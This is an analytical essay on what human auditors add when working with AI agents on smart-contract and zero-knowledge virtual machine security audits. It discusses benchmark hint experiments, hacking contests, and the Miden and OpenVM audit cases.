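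People also reject valid reports. A thief took $334,000 from the blockchain project ZetaChain by exploiting a type of flaw that researchers had already reported to its bounty programme. According to AMBCrypto's *Did ZetaChain ignore a bug report that could have prevented $334K exploit?*, the team admitted that it had dismissed the initial reports. At $150 an hour, the stolen money would have paid someone to check more than 2,200 reports for an hour each.

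## What people add when they work with agents

Besides triage, people choose what the agents examine, explain what the code is supposed to do, and look for bugs themselves.

In Dedaub's experiment, the agents together found 48 serious bugs. The auditors' reports added another 29, raising the total by 60% to 77. But the auditors and agents worked separately, so these figures don't measure what people add by guiding agents. The auditors also cost much more than the agents, and spending their fee on more agent runs might have found some of the 29 extra bugs.

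### What a fair test would compare

A fair test would give the same unseen code and the same budget to experts working alone, agents working alone, and experts working with agents. Suppose each group has $9,600 to review 10,000 lines of code, and auditors cost $150 an hour. Dedaub's most expensive pipeline costs about $756 for that much code.

| Group | What $9,600 buys |
|---|---|
| Experts alone | 64 hours of auditors' time |
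| Agents alone | 12 runs of the pipeline |
| Experts with agents | About 59 hours and one run |

The third group gives up only five hours of auditors' time for the run, so the run doesn't have to find much to be worthwhile. But the agents working alone get 12 runs, which could use different models and find different bugs. A test that allowed these agents only one run would make the experts look more valuable than they are.

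A fourth group would help isolate the value of guidance. Its experts and agents would share the budget but not see each other's work until the end. If the cooperating group found no more bugs than the fourth group, the experts would be contributing mainly by searching for bugs themselves rather than by guiding the agents.

Each group would need different experts of similar skill, because anyone who reviewed the same code twice would remember it from the first review. The judges shouldn't know which group wrote a report, and the answer key should include every real bug any group found. The test would also need many codebases, since even Dedaub's eight audits were too few to rule out chance.

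Nobody seems to have tested what people add when they work with agents on smart contracts. Mansouri compared only unaided auditors with unaided agents. Least Authority, a security firm, used agents to audit software for the cryptocurrency Zcash. It said that with more time it would have measured how well AI-assisted searches work at different levels of scope and focus.

### Results from hacking contests

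The closest thing to a three-way comparison of people, AI agents, and people working with AI comes from a capture-the-flag contest, in which teams earn points by breaking into deliberately vulnerable programs. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, studied a 24-hour university contest with 17 new challenges. They gave 41 of the 95 contestants an AI assistant, and ran 12 combinations of model and scaffold on the same challenges without human help.

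The best agent solved 12 challenges at a computing cost of $96. It scored 4,900 of the 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams. Its developers then returned to the five challenges it had failed, this time watching the agent and stepping in when it got stuck. Together they solved two more, which raised the score to 5,700 and put them first.

Some of that gain may have come from the second attempt rather than the human help. The researchers don't report giving the agent another unaided try at the same five challenges.

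For one of the two extra solutions, the agent had used up its budget trying to run a program that needed a display, on a machine that didn't have one. A person told it to analyse the program's code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and later prompted it to look at more of the code. Telling the agent to change its approach took some expertise, but supplying the file didn't, and would have been unnecessary with a better-equipped test machine.

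Most human teams scored below the best agent even though many contestants had an AI assistant. Tang and colleagues found that people often limited the results by writing poor prompts and leaving out context the model needed. Some beginners just repeated their requests in the hope of a better answer. People with more expertise gave more technical detail and got better results. Of the 41 participants, 34 were undergraduates and only three counted as experts, so professional auditors would probably use an assistant much better.

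*The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a larger contest between teams with and without AI, which the training company Hack The Box held in November 2025. Teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams, but among the top 5% the ratio was only 1.69. The only team to finish all 36 challenges was human-only, and the best team with AI solved 32. AI seems to have helped average teams more than the best ones, though the results don't separate the contributions of people and agents within a team.

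*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) tested ten professionals and several AI agents on finding vulnerabilities in a university network of about 8,000 machines. The best agent, ARTEMIS, found nine valid vulnerabilities and outperformed nine of the ten professionals. The study had no group of professionals working with agents, so it can't show whether the best professional would have found more with ARTEMIS's help.

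### The hint experiment on EVMbench

EVMbench's makers tested a form of guidance by giving an agent hints. Peng and colleagues report that this "human-provided context" raised the agent's exploit score from 65.2% to 95.7%. They also give a more detailed set of figures for GPT-5.2:

| What the agent received | Exploit score |
|---|---|
| No hints | 62.5% |
| Hints about the faulty mechanism | 76.4% |
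| The same hints plus "grading-level" hints | 95.8% |

The two sets of figures probably describe the same experiment on two versions of the benchmark, one with 24 bugs and one with 23. Hints raised the number of bugs the agent exploited from 15 (62.5%) to 23 (95.8%) in the first version, and from 15 (65.2%) to 22 (95.7%) in the second.

Hints also helped agents fix bugs. GPT-5.2 scored 90.2% in patch mode when told which mechanism was broken, while the best agent without hints scored 41.5% at launch. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in finding the flaw, so a person who can point an agent to the right place can help it a lot.

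But the people who wrote the hints knew the answers. For a pool with a rounding bug, their hint might say that the withdrawal function rounds in the customer's favour. An auditor who hadn't yet found the bug could only suggest something broader, such as checking the rounding wherever money enters or leaves the pool.

More than half of the improvement came from the grading-level hints. Their name suggests that they described what the grader would check, which an auditor wouldn't have when reviewing new code.

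An auditor's suspicions may also be wrong, unlike hints from an answer key. Suppose a correct hint raises an agent's chance of success from 62.5% to 76.4%, but a wrong one lowers it to 50% by sending the agent to the wrong code. If half the hints are wrong, the agent's average chance of success is about 63%, hardly better than with no hints.

The score without hints is uncertain. In the re-run by Peng and colleagues, GPT-5.2 scored at most 37.5% on exploitation, 25 points below its unhinted score in the original experiment. That difference is larger than the 14 points that the mechanism hints added.

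Auditors also need to find bugs more than they need to exploit them. Anthropic's test on logic bugs is more relevant here, since telling the agent which rule was broken nearly doubled the number of bugs it found, but those rules came from the known answers too.

A more realistic experiment would have auditors spend a few hours on unfamiliar code and write hints without seeing an answer key. An agent could then search the code with those hints, with a standard checklist, and with neither. This would be much cheaper than the full three-way test, because an agent keeps no memory between runs and can therefore examine the same code under all three conditions.

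### The Miden audit

Two audits from 2026 show in more detail how people and agents divide the work. Both concern zero-knowledge virtual machines, which run a program and produce a proof that it ran correctly. A blockchain can check the proof instead of repeating the computation. These machines support smart contracts but aren't ordinary smart contracts.

The person who runs the program and produces the proof, called the prover, may be dishonest. To save work, the program may check an answer the prover supplies instead of computing it. For example, if the prover claims that 17 divided by 5 is 3 with a remainder of 2, the program can confirm that 3 × 5 + 2 = 17, but it must also check that the remainder is smaller than 5. Otherwise, a dishonest prover could claim 2 with a remainder of 7, because 2 × 5 + 7 is also 17. The main flaws found in both audits were missing checks of this general kind.

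The developers of one such machine, Miden, approached Trail of Bits in late 2025. The job included reviewing a library of cryptographic code written in Miden's own assembly language, which the reviewers had never seen. The language's instructions take unnamed inputs from the top of a stack of values, so a reader has to track the stack to know what each instruction does.

The reviewers had six months to prepare because the code wasn't finished. Dahlgren says they decided which tools they would need and that agents built them. Within a few days, Anthropic's Claude had built a working prototype of a tool for navigating the code.

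The largest project was a decompiler, which translates the assembly code into a more readable form. It took several months and more than 100 sets of AI-generated changes. Claude planned and wrote the code, and OpenAI's Codex reviewed it. Agents then translated random samples of the library and compared the results with the originals, and every error they found became a permanent test. The reviewers knew that some code couldn't be translated reliably, so they limited the tool to the parts it could get right.

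The agents also built a static analysis engine, which looks for suspicious patterns in code without running it. They modeled the virtual machine mathematically in the proof language Lean, and this work produced 95 proofs that parts of the library behave correctly.

Dahlgren credits the tools with finding several real security issues. In one, the library failed to validate an input from the prover, so a malicious prover could have forged signatures and stolen funds from account holders. The agents contributed to this discovery mainly by building the tools, and the reviewers by working out in advance what would make the code easier to check.

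The 95 proofs require less trust in the agents than an ordinary bug report does, because a computer checks every step. People still have to make sure that each proof is about the right property and that the model matches the real machine.

Nobody reviewed the same library without the tools, so their benefit is hard to measure. The benefit would probably be smaller for a typical smart contract, because Solidity already has tools for navigating and analysing code, and few projects can wait six months for an audit.

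### The OpenVM case

In the second case, an agent found the flaw more directly. In early 2026, zkSecurity scanned OpenVM, a virtual machine, first with plain models and then with instructions its experts had written. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) reports that the models made accurate observations and rated several of them critical or high, but none was exploitable. Newer models gave the same result.

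The firm then ran its own agent, zkao, for more than nine and a half hours. Staff looked through the agent's many findings, and one stood out. A library used to verify signatures and proofs accepted a value from the prover without checking it properly, so a malicious prover could make a false claim pass. Only programs that used this library were affected.

zkao wrote a detailed report of the flaw and a small working demonstration. People confirmed that it was exploitable, worked out which projects it affected and reported it to OpenVM's developers. The developers agreed with zkao's critical rating and fixed the flaw.

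People also contributed before the search began. They built their experts' methods into zkao and chose to run it on OpenVM. That choice broke their own rule of running zkao only on projects where plain models had already found a real bug.

Chaliasos and Pham think the plain models failed because they examined the code one module at a time. Two modules can each be secure alone but unsafe together, so an agent needs to record what each module assumes about the others. This agrees with the evidence that agents struggle with bugs spread over several contracts. But a single bug is weak evidence that zkao's design made the difference, since a plain model might have found it on another attempt.

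The staff didn't have time to examine all of zkao's findings in depth, so they may have overlooked other real bugs. zkSecurity had the same problem on a larger scale when it scanned more than 200 cryptography projects. Its *AI meets Cryptography 1* reports over a thousand possible bugs and calls triage the biggest bottleneck. The firm had to concentrate on popular, well-maintained projects.

People also had to judge how serious the bugs were. zkSecurity compared the AI's severity ratings with Cloudflare's for seven bugs in a cryptography library that Cloudflare maintains. The AI agreed with Cloudflare on two, rated four too high and one too low.

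Experts disagreed about severity as well. zkSecurity's staff reported the underrated bug as critical, and Cloudflare rated it high. Cloudflare rated another bug low, even though it completely broke a type of proof, because it had little effect on the company's services. An outside reviewer, human or AI, can't learn how a bug affects those services from the code alone.

### How much work people may still have

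Trail of Bits gives the clearest figures for how an audit firm divides work between AI and auditors. In *How we made Trail of Bits AI-native (so far)*, Guido, who runs the company, says that AI first discovers about 20% of the bugs the firm reports to clients, and that an auditor validates every one. The figures date from around March 2026, so the share is probably higher now.

Guido also says that on certain projects the firm went from finding about 15 bugs a week to 200, though he doesn't say how many of the 200 were serious. Such projects must have been rare. If AI found all 185 extra bugs, and auditors found 15 a week without AI on every other project, only about one week in 50 could have been this productive without pushing AI's overall share of bugs above 20%.

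Mansouri believes that newer models try to direct themselves but that an experienced auditor still gives better instructions. Peng and colleagues argue that auditors contribute knowledge of the project, an attacker's way of thinking, and the ability to reject false reports. They add that benchmarks usually run an agent once without feedback, whereas an auditor can ask follow-up questions and redirect the search. Both views come from people at firms that sell security services, and neither is based on a direct comparison between an auditor's instructions and a model's own plan.

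A case from Zcash suggests that human direction matters. According to Axiom, which uses formal proofs to check systems like OpenVM, Zcash disclosed in June 2026 that a missing check could have let someone create unlimited counterfeit coins. The flaw had gone unnoticed through four years of testing and audits. One of Anthropic's models found it during a security researcher's targeted review. Nobody knows whether the model would have found it if told only to look for bugs.

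Agents also appear to need less direction than before. In Dedaub's second run, plain models beat the purpose-built agents from June, which had much more human guidance built in. The simplest methods also worked best in Anthropic's test on logic bugs. Trail of Bits now gives Codex an open-ended objective and a condition for success, then lets it work independently until it meets that condition. A person still sets both but no longer plans each step.

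People may also do less of the checking. zkSecurity says its agent, zkao, already does much of the validation its staff used to do, and that one of the agent's main purposes is to reduce the human part. Formal proofs may change even faster. In July 2025, Category Labs spent four person-weeks proving by hand that any transaction its blockchain design accepts will be able to pay its fees. The team now says it wouldn't be surprised if agents could do more than 95% of that proof, though this is a guess.

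People may be needed for longer to explain what the code is meant to do, because some of that isn't written down. But this knowledge belongs mainly to a project's developers, and auditors get much of it by asking them. An agent that could read the design documents and question the developers might get the same information without an auditor.
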